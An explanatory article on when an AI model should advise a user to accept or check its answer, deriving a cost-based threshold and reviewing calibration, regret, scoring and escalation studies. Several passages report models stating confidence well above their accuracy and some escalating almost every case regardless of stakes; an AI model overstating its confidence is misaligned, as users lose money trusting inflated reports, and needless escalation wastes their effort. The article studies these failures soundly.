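# Advising people whether to accept or check an answer produced by an AI model

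## When checking an answer is worth its cost

Suppose a user has asked a chatbot built on a large language model to work out a deduction, and now asks whether the figure can go straight into a tax return. The chatbot can recommend using the figure as it stands or looking it up in the form's instructions first. Either reply is reliance advice, meaning a model's recommendation to a person to accept an existing answer or to check it first. Checking means spending time, money or effort to find out whether the answer is right, and accepting means using the answer without doing so.

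Tax is a fair test case because chatbots handle some of it well and some of it badly. The New York Times gave four chatbots eight fictional tax cases, and their figures for the refund or amount owed were wrong by more than $2,000 on average, according to *A word to the wise* (2026), The Star's reprint of the newspaper's article. The same chatbots did well on simple tax questions. Newer models may do better on both, but a gap between easy and hard requests is likely to remain. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent organisation within the US tax authority, told taxpayers not to rely solely on AI-generated tax information. That warning applies equally to a question about a filing deadline and to a complete return, but advice about relying on AI is useful only if it distinguishes between them.

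### Neighbouring decisions

A statement of confidence ("I am 95% sure of this figure") can inform advice on whether to check an answer, but it is not itself a recommendation. The user still has to work out whether 95% is enough for a tax return, though it might be plenty for a rough household budget.

Abstention, when a model declines to answer, happens before the user has anything to accept. In the tax case, the user already has the model's figure, so the model can no longer avoid an error by abstaining. The user can still choose whether to accept the figure or check it.

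Escalation is a model's decision to hand a case to a person instead of acting on its own prediction. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) describes an agent that predicts, for example, whether a lender will approve a loan, and then either implements the prediction or passes the case to a human, who pays a labour cost for dealing with it. The calculation is similar to the one for advising a user whether to check an answer, but the agent can carry out its own decision, while a chatbot that advises on a tax figure can only recommend. The paper also treats the human's preference as the correct answer, so an escalated case never ends in an error, whereas a user who checks a tax figure may well read the wrong line of the instructions.

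Compliance is whether the person does what the advice recommends. Researchers study it by observing people. For instance, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examines how explanations in ordinary language affect people's reliance on AI advice in a fact-checking task. People can ignore good advice and follow bad advice, so a compliance rate alone doesn't show whether the advice was right.

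### The accept-or-check rule

Let p be the probability that the answer is right, and d the probability that a check catches an error when there is one. The error cost L is the loss if the person uses a wrong answer, and the checking cost c is the cost of a check, whether or not it finds anything. Both must be in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes. For simplicity, the derivation assumes that the person repairs a caught error at no further cost and that a check never leads the person to throw out a right answer.

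Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, the chance of an error times what the error costs. Checking costs c for certain, and some errors still slip through, with probability (1 − d)(1 − p), so its expected cost is c + (1 − d)(1 − p)L. Subtracting one from the other shows that checking is cheaper when

d(1 − p)L > c.

The left-hand side is the value of a check, which is the expected loss it prevents before subtracting the cost of checking. With a perfect check (d = 1), the condition becomes p < 1 − c/L. 1 − c/L is the break-even confidence, the probability of being right at which accepting and checking have the same expected cost. The advice should be to accept the answer when p is above this value and to check it when p is below.

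Take an answer that is right with probability 0.95 and a perfect check that costs 2.

| Error cost L | Expected loss from accepting | Cost of checking | Break-even confidence | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.80 | accept |
| 40 | 2.00 | 2 | 0.95 | either |
| 100 | 5.00 | 2 | 0.98 | check |

The model's confidence is the same in every row, but the advice changes because it also depends on L and c. Without information about L and c, a model has no basis for choosing between the two recommendations, even if its estimate of p is exact.

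In the tax case, L depends on the direction of the error. A user whose figure leaves the tax $2,000 short owes that $2,000 anyway, so the error itself costs only the penalty and interest. According to the IRS's *Accuracy-related penalty* page, the penalty is 20% of the part of an underpayment that the IRS attributes to negligence, or at most $400 here. If the user instead overpays by $2,000 and nobody notices, the user loses the full amount. If a reliable check takes an hour that the user values at $30, the break-even confidence is 0.925 for the $400 loss and 0.985 for the $2,000 loss. A figure that is right with probability 0.95 is therefore worth checking for the larger loss but not for the smaller one. Skipping the check can also raise L, since the IRS lists failure to check a deduction that seems too good to be true among the possible signs of negligence.

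### Chow's reject option

The threshold comes from pattern recognition. C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for a classifier with a reject option, which lets it withhold a label in a doubtful case. Recent work such as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) still traces abstention at low confidence to him. Part of the idea was already in his 1957 paper, *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, which treated the machine reading of damaged print as a problem of minimising expected risk, with weights set in advance for the consequences of each decision. His alternative criterion was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate.

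*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a form of Chow's problem in which a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs c. The best classifier rejects when the probability of its most likely label is at most 1 − c. In the accept-or-check problem, where a check costs c and accepting a wrong answer costs L, dividing both costs by L gives the same threshold, 1 − c/L. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives each outcome its own cost and relates the threshold to a ratio, which is the cost of rejecting minus the cost of being right, divided by the cost of being wrong minus the cost of being right. When a right answer costs nothing, that ratio is c/L. The two problems match exactly only if checks are perfect, because a rejected case in Chow's problem cannot become an error later.

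A model that gives reliance advice can be imprecise about p as long as it puts p on the correct side of the break-even confidence. Likewise, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a rejection cost of 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability exceeds 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8. How much imprecision is tolerable depends on the stakes. In the table above, a model that cannot tell 0.95 from 0.99 still gives the right advice at L = 10, where the threshold is 0.80, but can give the wrong advice at L = 100, where the threshold is 0.98.

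### Checks that miss errors

Most checks miss some errors. If the check in the example catches only 30% of errors, then at L = 100 its value is 0.3 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.50, which is less than its cost of 2. The right advice changes from check to accept, even though the answer is no more reliable. The check would have to catch more than 40% of errors to be worth making. In general, the break-even confidence is 1 − c/(dL), where d is the fraction of errors the check catches. Here it is about 0.933. If c exceeds dL, the check isn't worth making however doubtful the answer is. Accepting an answer that is probably wrong is then a poor choice too, and the person may do better to discard it.

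*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives a nearly identical condition for pipelines in which one language-model agent passes its work to the next. Its version has an additional factor for errors that enter after the check, such as when the user in the tax case verifies the figure and then mistypes it. Without that factor, the paper's condition is that a check is worthwhile when its cost is at most the error cost times the chance of an error times the catch rate. Its simulations test the algebra on synthetic data and give no evidence about deployed systems, but this section relies only on the algebra.

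The same reasoning applies to choosing between checks. For a fixed chance of error, a more expensive check is worth choosing over a cheaper one when the extra cost is no more than the expected loss times the increase in the share of errors caught. Suppose p is still 0.95, and the user can either glance over the figure at a cost of 0.50 and catch 30% of errors, or check it fully at a cost of 2 and catch them all. The glance is worth making once L passes about 33, and the full check becomes the better choice once L passes about 43. Good advice may therefore have to specify which check to make.

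The catch rate is hard to know when the check and the answer share a weakness. Anand and Singh include a test that takes few resources but becomes unreliable when the tool it runs on degrades, which the user cannot observe directly. As the user's belief in degradation grows, the best policy moves away from that test, in some cases to no check at all, because the reliable alternative takes too many resources. A similar concern applies to asking a chatbot to check its own figure. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the confidence that models assign to an answer when it is presented as the assistant's and when it is presented as the user's. For one cluster of incorrect answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the assistant. A second look by the same model in the same conversation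 may therefore have a low d, and a user who treats it as a full check will overestimate its value.

Relaxing the two simplifying assumptions makes checking less attractive. If a caught error costs r to repair, the check saves only L − r each time it succeeds. The tax user, for example, still needs the right figure after a check shows that the first one is wrong. A check can also reject a correct answer, a mistake that *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) separates from accepting an incorrect one. If a check rejects correct answers at rate f, and each false rejection costs h, the condition becomes d(1 − p)L > c + pfh.

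False alarms matter most where answers are usually right. Suppose a check catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of right answers. If 95 out of 100 answers are right, it flags 4.5 wrong answers and 9.5 right ones on average, so about two in three flags are false. If only 50 are right, one flag in ten is false. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that detect faulty citations, similarly reports that checking citations with a language model is worthwhile only in a narrow range of settings, chiefly where faulty citations are common or where a human reviewer later filters out the false alarms.

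### Calibration and overstated confidence

So far p has been the true probability that the answer is right, but a model supplies only an estimate of it. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence should be correct, and likewise at every other level. Chow's rule depends on calibration. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that the rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are inexact estimates from data, as they normally are.

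DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if a model overstates every probability by μ, comparing the stated probability with the correct threshold is the same as comparing the true probability with a threshold that is lower by μ. Expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether the model overstates or understates the probabilities. The proof concerns escalation, but it uses only the two costs and the threshold, so it applies unchanged to accept-or-check advice when the check is perfect.

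Current models' stated confidence can be biased enough to change the advice. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by frontier models, reports that in its top confidence band OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98 out of 100 but was right about 82% of the time. In the example with c = 2 and a perfect check, the break-even confidence at L = 40 is 0.95, so a stated confidence of 0.98 leads to the advice to accept. The true expected loss from accepting is 0.18 × 40 = 7.20, against 2 for checking, so the user is worse off by an average of 5.20 per answer. Decision theorists call this extra expected loss over the best available action regret. The overstated confidence changes the advice from "check" to "accept" for every L between about 11 and 100. Outside that range it has no effect, because below 11 the user should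 accept even at 0.82, and above 100 the user should check even at 0.98.

Understated confidence leads people to check answers they could have used. A needless check wastes at most c, but wrongly skipping a check can lose nearly L − c in expectation when the answer is almost sure to be wrong. When L is much larger than c, overconfidence is therefore the bias to worry about, and it seems to be common. In the part of the same audit's test with buried evidence, models from the six laboratories it covered gave 167 wrong answers, 120 of them with a stated confidence above 80.

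A more capable model is not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, though greater scale and reasoning effort generally helped. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of resolving each of 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The average estimate was 0.617, and the observed success rate was 0.103. These estimates measure confidence in being able to solve a problem, not confidence in a finished answer, so the figure should not go into the rule as it stands. But the result shows how far a model's self-assessment can be from its actual performance on very hard problems, where it has few easy cases to go by.

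### Errors that a calibrated score hides

A chatbot that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but the score doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) draws the same distinction between calibration and informativeness, using two calibrated predictors, only one of which is informative.

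Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, give a case in which the errors behind such a score are entirely predictable. Every answer has a confidence of 0.8, 80% are right, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. Suppose a perfect check costs 2 and an error costs 8, so that the break-even confidence is 0.75. Based on the score alone, the best advice is to accept everything, at an expected cost of 1.60 per answer, compared with 2 for checking everything. A model that could identify the faulty group could advise checking only those answers, at an average cost of 0.40. Adjusting the score cannot achieve this reduction, because all the answers have the same score. Dey and colleagues also found in experiments that making confidence scores more accurate, as measured by squared error, does not necessarily lead to better decisions about which answers to review.

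## Scoring a recommendation to accept or check

A direct test of reliance advice keeps the question and the answer the same and changes only the costs. It has five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and fix one model-written answer to each. Some of these must be wrong.
2. In a fresh conversation that doesn't mention costs, ask the model under test how likely each fixed answer is to be right.
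3. In another fresh conversation, show it the same question and answer together with an error cost, a checking cost and the share of errors that the check catches. Ask whether the user should accept the answer or check it first.
4. Repeat step 3 with other costs, leaving every other word unchanged.
5. Use the answer key to work out what a user who followed each recommendation would have paid.

If the model could answer again in step 3, a higher error cost might change its answer, and p would then change along with L. With the answer fixed, a change in the advice can come only from the costs or from random variation between runs. The error costs should also give break-even confidences that cover the range of the model's stated confidence. With a perfect check that costs 2, error costs from 4 to 400 give break-even confidences from 0.5 to 0.995, and a model that states a confidence of 0.97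 should switch from accept to check between error costs of 40 and 100.

Step 2 needs its own conversation because a model that gives a number and a recommendation in one reply can adjust one to match the other. Even in a separate conversation, the score can depend on the wording of the request. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that equivalent ways of asking for confidence in the same answer can change the score enough to alter decisions based on a threshold. A tester should therefore use several wordings and report how often changing the wording changes the result.

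### The nearest existing experiments

No published study appears to have run this test on answers meant for a person, but several come close. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's escalation experiments, the model decides what to do with its own prediction. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tests whether a model's choice between answering and abstaining changes with the penalty for an error, but there is no existing answer to check. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and can, for instance, rely on the partner's work, test it or take over. They specify every cost and probability, so they can calculate the best action, but the model makes its own decision rather than advising someone else.

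*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation of a person who will use the model's answer. The researchers gave five frontier models documents containing a false claim about something the models had reliably got right in an earlier test. The user's request was either low-stakes, such as updating a personal blog, or high-stakes, such as drafting an official leaflet. The researchers expected a risk-sensitive model to comply less and flag the false claim more when the stakes were higher, the subject was riskier or the document looked more credible. None of the five did so on every comparison, though GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B came nearest. Because the stakes were described in words, not numbers, the experiment can show whether models warn users more often as the stakes rise, but not whether they warn them often enough.

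A model that misuses costs in its own decisions may well misuse them when it advises someone else. This is an inference, and testing the model's advice directly would settle it.

### Expected cost and the trivial policies

The simplest score is the loss to a user who follows the advice. If checking is perfect, each recommendation to check has a loss of c, and each recommendation to accept has a loss of L if the answer is wrong and zero if it is right. The average over many answers estimates the advice's expected loss.

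Useful advice has to beat two policies that need no advice, accepting every answer and checking every answer. Suppose two of ten answers are wrong, each check adds 1 to the user's loss and catches any error, and each wrong answer accepted adds L. If a model flags three answers for checking and one of them is wrong, the user's loss is 3 + L, because the other wrong answer is among the seven accepted. The loss would be 2L from accepting everything and 10 from checking everything.

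| Policy | Cost at L = 2 | Cost at L = 5 | Cost at L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Check everything | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Follow the advice | 5 | 8 | 23 |
| Check only the two wrong answers | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Following the advice leads to a higher total loss than accepting everything at L = 2, and a higher total loss than checking everything at L = 20. The flags are still informative, since one in three flagged answers is wrong, compared with one in seven of the others. At L = 5, following them reduces the total loss by 2 compared with either accepting or checking everything, and they are worth following whenever L is between 3 and 7.

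The problem is that the model flagged the same three answers however large the loss L from an error was. Someone who knew the error rates of the flagged and unflagged answers would check nothing when L is below 3, the flagged answers when L is between 3 and 7, and all ten when L is above 7. The total loss under that policy is never higher than under the better of the trivial policies. Scoring the advice by how many answers it sorts correctly would hide the problem, because that number is seven out of ten whatever L is.

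The choice of error costs can also make good flags look useless. Partial information about which answers are wrong helps most when always accepting and always checking cost the same, which here is at L = 5. If a test uses only very low and very high error costs, a model that can tell right answers from wrong ones will score little better than one that can't.

### Regret

Total cost depends partly on how many answers are wrong, which the adviser doesn't control. Regret counts only the cost above that of the best action for the same answer. With a perfect check, a wrong recommendation has a regret of |(1 − p)L − c|. At p = 0.95 and c = 2, advice to accept has a regret of 0.10 when L = 42 and 3.00 when L = 100. Regret gives almost no weight to wrong recommendations near the break-even point because they do almost no harm.

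The best action depends on p, not on whether the answer turns out to be right. At L = 100, checking is the right advice for an answer with p = 0.95, even though the check will usually find nothing wrong. Scoring the advice with hindsight, as in the last row of the table, would count every check of a right answer as a mistake, and an adviser would need the answer key to meet that standard.

With real questions, nobody knows p for a single answer. A tester can group answers with similar stated confidence and count how many are right, but this treats all the answers in a group alike. Chu and Huang avoid the problem by specifying the probabilities. They measure regret assuming that all later decisions are the best ones, then normalise it by the gap between the best and worst actions. Regret and accuracy can rank models differently. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose the best action slightly less often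 than Gemini 3.8 Flash (90.1% against 93.2%), but its mistakes lost less relative to what was at stake, so its average normalised regret was lower (1.19% against 3.72%).

This normalisation would not work for accept-or-check advice. With only two actions, the wrong one is also the worst one, so every wrong recommendation would have a normalised regret of 1. The average would then be the share of wrong recommendations. Dividing the regret by the checking cost instead preserves the size of the mistake, so the regret of 3.00 in the example becomes 1.5 checks.

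### Direction and scale

A tester can also compare a model's recommendations with one another, without knowing p or having an answer key. If L rises while everything else stays the same, the advice may change from accept to check but should never change from check to accept. The reverse holds if only c rises.

A model would pass this test even if it always recommended checking, or if it switched at L = 1,000 when it should switch at 40. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju locate the switch by plotting how often a model escalates against how accurate it is, and finding the accuracy at which the escalation rate crosses 50%. A tester could make the same plot with recommendations to check in place of escalations, then compare the threshold the model actually uses with 1 − c/L.

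The direction test also assumes that accepting and checking are the only options. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a study of agents that act on stored information, adds the option of not acting and shows that, with an imperfect check, the demand for checking can rise and then collapse as errors become more harmful. Suppose an answer is right with probability 0.95, checking it carries a loss of 2 and catches 90% of errors, and discarding it carries a loss of 20, whether or not the user has checked it. The best action is to accept until L, the loss from using a wrong answer, reaches about 64, to check until L reaches 3,420, and to discard the answer after that. At very high values of L, even an answer that passes the check is too risky to use, so checking cannot change the decision. If a test allows only accepting and checking, the prompt should state this, or a sensible refusal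 to use the answer will look like an error.

Multiplying L and c by the same number should not change the advice, because the break-even confidence depends only on their ratio. A model that recommends accepting when L is $40 and c is $2, but checking when L is $40,000 and c is $2,000, is responding to the size of the amounts. This can be reasonable, because a loss of $40,000 could ruin someone who would hardly notice losing $40. The prompt should therefore say that the user wants the lowest average cost, or use small amounts throughout.

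### Bad confidence and bad use of it

Step 2 of the test lets the tester find out why advice is bad, which regret alone doesn't show. The tester compares the losses from three pieces of advice: the model's actual advice, the threshold rule's advice based on the model's stated confidence, and the rule's advice based on the share of such answers that are really right. The gap between the first two losses comes from how the model uses its confidence, and the gap between the last two comes from the confidence itself.

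In the earlier case, answers are right 82% of the time, an error costs 40, and a perfect check costs 2, so accepting an answer costs 7.20 on average.

| Stated confidence | Actual advice | Cost of the advice | Cost of the rule with stated confidence | Cost of the rule with the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | accept | 7.20 | 7.20 | 2 |
| 0.82 | accept | 7.20 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.98 | check | 2 | 7.20 | 2 |

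The models in the top two rows give the same bad advice but need different repairs. The one that reports 0.98 applies the rule correctly to the wrong confidence, so correcting that number would fix its advice. The one that reports 0.82 has the right confidence but doesn't follow the rule. A few lines of code that compared 0.82 with 0.95 would fix its advice.

The model in the bottom row gives good advice that contradicts its own confidence. Two faults may cancel out at these costs, or the recommendation may reflect doubts that the confidence number leaves out. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in a multiple-choice version of their test. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict between a document and their knowledge much more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. A mismatch between confidence and advice is therefore a sign of inconsistency, but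 the tester has to look at the costs to see which was the better guide.

Another way to isolate the use of confidence is to state p in the prompt. Chu and Huang did something similar in 24 of their scenarios by giving models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence. This corrected some errors and introduced others, so a model can still make the wrong decision when given the correct probability.

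### The Behavioral Alignment Score

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which applies the threshold rule to a model's stated confidence and averages the results over all possible thresholds. The score doesn't use a recommendation from the model.

The score starts from a person who either uses an answer or abstains. Using a right answer is worth 1, abstaining is worth 0, and using a wrong answer is worth −t/(1 − t), where t lies between 0 and 1. If the answer is right with probability p, using it has an expected value of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is zero when p = t. So t is the break-even confidence. Someone who trusts a stated confidence of s will use the answer whenever t is at most s and abstain otherwise. Giving every t equal weight and adding up the values from 0 to s produces a score for each answer:

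- s if the answer is right
- s + ln(1 − s) if the answer is wrong

BAS is the average score over all answers. A model that reports s when the true probability is p has an expected score of s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). The derivative with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero only at s = p, so a model gets the highest expected score by reporting the true probability.

Wu and colleagues present BAS as a measure for abstention, but it also applies exactly to accept-or-check decisions when the check is perfect. Compared with checking, accepting a right answer saves c and accepting a wrong one loses L − c. In units of c, these are 1 and −(L/c − 1), and L/c − 1 equals t/(1 − t) when t = 1 − c/L. BAS is therefore the average amount, in units of c, that a user saves by following the model's confidence instead of checking everything. A negative score means that checking everything would have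 been better.

The average depends on how common different stakes are. Weighting every t equally puts half the weight on cases where an error is less than twice as bad as having to check, and only 1% on cases where it is more than 100 times as bad. The paper allows other weightings for high-stakes uses.

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on medical questions, competition mathematics and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. All twelve had a negative BAS on SimpleQA. Their results also differ from expected calibration error (ECE), a common measure that groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Lower ECE is better, while higher BAS is better. Three of the SimpleQA results show the disagreement:

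| Model | Accuracy | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 68.1% | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 68.8% | −1.26 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | 82.6% | −1.63 |

Llama has the best ECE of the three and the worst BAS. In the mathematics test, too, Llama's ECE was slightly better than Mistral Medium's (52.8% against 54.8%), but its BAS was much worse (−3.81 against −1.42). Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between these two models to Llama's many wrong answers with a confidence close to 1. A wrong answer has a BAS of −2.93 at a confidence of 0.98 and −5.91 at 0.999, but the two affect ECE almost equally. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to evaluate agents, likewise warns that a single error with near-certain confidence can dominate the score.

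Whether that penalty is appropriate depends on the user's stakes. Confidence levels of 0.98 and 0.999 lead to the same advice unless an error is between 50 and 1,000 times as bad for the user as having to check. For a user who never faces stakes that high, the extra penalty is irrelevant, and Llama's low score may exaggerate the harm from its confidence. BAS also adds less to log loss than to ECE. Log loss is an older score with the same logarithmic penalty for confident errors, and Wu and colleagues found that it was highly correlated with BAS across their models and tests.

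The models in these tests are no longer current, but the experiments also show how much a BAS depends on the prompt. Llama's SimpleQA score was −2.97 when it gave its answer and confidence together, −2.05 when it gave its confidence in a separate step, and −0.25 when it listed three candidate answers with a probability for each. Accuracy barely changed. The separate step, which the fixed-answer test uses, did not help every model. Grok-3 Mini's score fell from −0.86 to −0.92.

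Correcting the confidence scores with a separate set of questions helped more. It reduced Llama's ECE from 68.1% to 1.5% and raised its BAS to 0.024. But a model that was right 19.4% of the time and reported 19.4% confidence for every answer would get a BAS of about 0.020. Llama's corrected scores were no longer harmful, but they gave users almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

### Recommendations with no answer key

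Many questions that people put to chatbots have no agreed answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. Nobody can then calculate the cost of an error from an answer key. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose measuring how widely a recommendation holds instead. They call this its epistemic warrant, and estimate it with a "reliance certificate" based on four tiers of tests:

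- **T0** repeats the original question ten times.
- **T1** changes the wording but not the decision, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse.
- **T2** narrows the question, for example to engineering students.
- **T3** broadens it or moves it to a related case, such as high-school students.

A recommendation fails a tier if the model's preference changes even once in that tier. A recommendation that fails T0 or T1 gets No Warrant, because the model doesn't consistently support it even for the original question. One that passes both but fails T2 gets Conditional Warrant, one that fails only T3 gets Basic Warrant, and one that passes every tier gets Strong Warrant.

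Vardi and Sedoc produced certificates for seven models on 100 questions with two options each. GPT-5.6 Sol had the fewest recommendations with No Warrant (25) and the most with Strong Warrant (36), while Llama 3.1 8B had 81 with No Warrant. These counts depend on how strict the tests are. A model that changes its preference in 5% of runs, independently, has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. It would then get No Warrant despite being fairly consistent. In such cases, the number of reversals at each tier, which the certificate keeps, is more informative than the category.

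The questions have no answer key, so the evidence that the certificate measures anything useful is indirect. On 40 further questions that experts had sorted into the four categories in advance, the average certificate rose in the expected order for all six models tested, and the trend was statistically significant for five. Exact agreement with the experts ranged from 30% for GPT-4.1 nano to 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the original 100 questions, people who answered the same questions agreed more when the warrant was stronger, significantly so for six of the seven models (with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.59). People can agree and still be wrong, so this doesn't show how often a user who follows a Strong Warrant recommendation would regret it.

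The certificate provides information that stated confidence misses. Asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat venue, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100% confidence in their choice, but both failed T0 and T1. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence when choosing whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its choice passed every tier. Across the 100 questions, warrant and confidence together predicted human agreement better than confidence alone, though the improvement was not statistically significant for GPT-5.6 Sol or Llama 3.1 8B.

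A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. Vardi and Sedoc note that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for every recommendation, and that testing too few variations can overstate the warrant but not understate it. None of the categories corresponds to a probability that a user could compare with a break-even confidence.

Vardi and Sedoc therefore describe the certificate as one input into a decision about reliance, not a "standalone action rule". The same certificate may be enough for a low-stakes, reversible decision but too little for a high-stakes one that is hard to undo. The right response also depends on how much effort verification takes and whether the user can consult an expert. The user can use the certificate to decide what to check first. For example, if the advice to buy a laptop has Conditional Warrant because it reverses for some kinds of student, the buyer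 should first find out which kind applies.

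## Act on a prediction or pass it to a person: the escalation experiments

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how confident a model has to be before it acts on its own prediction. In their escalation experiments, a model predicts one of two outcomes, then either implements the prediction or escalates the case to a person. Escalating carries a loss of c for human labour, implementing a wrong prediction carries a larger loss, L, and implementing a right one carries none. The best threshold is 1 − 1/R, where R is L/c, which is the break-even confidence for a perfect check. When R is 4, the threshold is 0.75.

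Their first theorem states that, for a calibrated model, this threshold, b, has a lower expected cost than any other. A model that uses a higher threshold t escalates cases with p between b and t that it should have implemented. Each of these adds c − (1 − p)L, which equals L(p − b), to the expected cost. If t is lower than b, the model implements cases it should have escalated, and each adds L(b − p). The avoidable cost is the sum of these amounts, so it depends on how many cases fall between the two thresholds and is zero if none do.

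### Finding the threshold a model uses

The researchers used four main tasks, each based on records of what people really decided:

- whether a guest will keep or cancel a hotel booking
- whether a lender will approve a loan application
- whether crowd workers will label a Wikipedia comment as toxic
- which of two films a viewer will rate more highly

Most prompts included a signal, a sentence about how similar cases turned out, taken from a simple statistical model. For example, one signal gave a 91% approval rate for applicants with a credit score above 700. A model that predicts approval for such an applicant therefore has a stated 0.91 chance of being right and doesn't need to estimate its own accuracy. The model makes its prediction in one turn of the conversation. In the next, it is shown the prediction and chooses whether to implement it or escalate. The main runs used 250 scenarios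 per condition and didn't mention costs.

A model's escalation curve plots the share of cases it escalates against the stated accuracy. A model that applied a threshold without noise would escalate every case below it and none above it. Real curves slope, so DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results and called the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% the implicit threshold. The last column of the table gives the ratio R for which that threshold would be best.

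| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching R |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted escalation rate is still above 50% when the stated accuracy is perfect. This value is an extrapolation and shows only that the model escalates very readily. The other thresholds are also approximate, because several curves rise in places as accuracy increases. But every model escalated less overall at higher accuracy, and the gaps between models are large. Model size doesn't explain these gaps, because the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

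### The same answer from a different assistant

If these models gave advice the way they made their own decisions, a user could get opposite recommendations by changing assistant. Suppose an answer has a 0.88 probability of being right, and the user doesn't say how bad an error would be or how much effort checking would take. GPT-5-mini, both Qwen models and Mistral Small would usually advise accepting the answer, and the other four would usually advise checking it. The advice could reverse even within one company's products, between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano.

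Neither group would be right for every user. Suppose an answer has a 12% chance of being wrong and a perfect check costs 2. If an error costs 8, accepting the answer costs 0.96 on average, so advice to check it has a regret of 1.04. If an error costs 40, accepting costs 4.80 on average, so advice to accept has a regret of 2.80.

The loss over many answers can be much more lopsided. Suppose the answers' chances of being right are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The avoidable loss per answer is then L(t − b)². With c = 1 and L = 4, this loss is 0.14 at a threshold of 0.56 and 0.12 at a threshold of 0.92, so the two thresholds are about equally good. With L = 20, it is 3.04 at the low threshold and only 0.02 at the high one. A user with high stakes who moves to a less cautious assistant could therefore lose a lot even if the answers are just as good.

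Other research suggests that models fill in missing preferences with defaults. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that a Llama model treated the decision maker's attitude to risk as unspecified and used a default that changed with the size of the stake. When the scenario specified who was deciding and for what purpose, the model was close to risk-neutral in 20 of 21 test settings. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found stable differences in risk-taking between models, and suggests that users may need a model whose style suits the task. For reliance advice, it would be simpler to tell the model how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much effort checking would take, provided that the model uses this information.

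The eight models in the escalation experiments are older than today's leading ones, so their thresholds are weak evidence of what a current assistant would do. The method still works for any model.

### Confidence inferred from escalation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the signal, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. To infer that estimate, they found the stated accuracy at which the model escalated at the same rate. For instance, if a model escalates 30% of cases both without a signal and when the stated accuracy is 85%, they take its self-estimated accuracy to be 85%.

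By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while average actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78%, but its self-estimates were as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and as much as 27 too high on toxic comments. Users would therefore get too many warnings about its answers on loans and too few about its answers on toxic comments.

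The method assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy. It also works poorly when a curve is flat or uneven, because one escalation rate can then match several accuracies. This is a particular concern for Mixtral, whose fitted line never falls to 50%.

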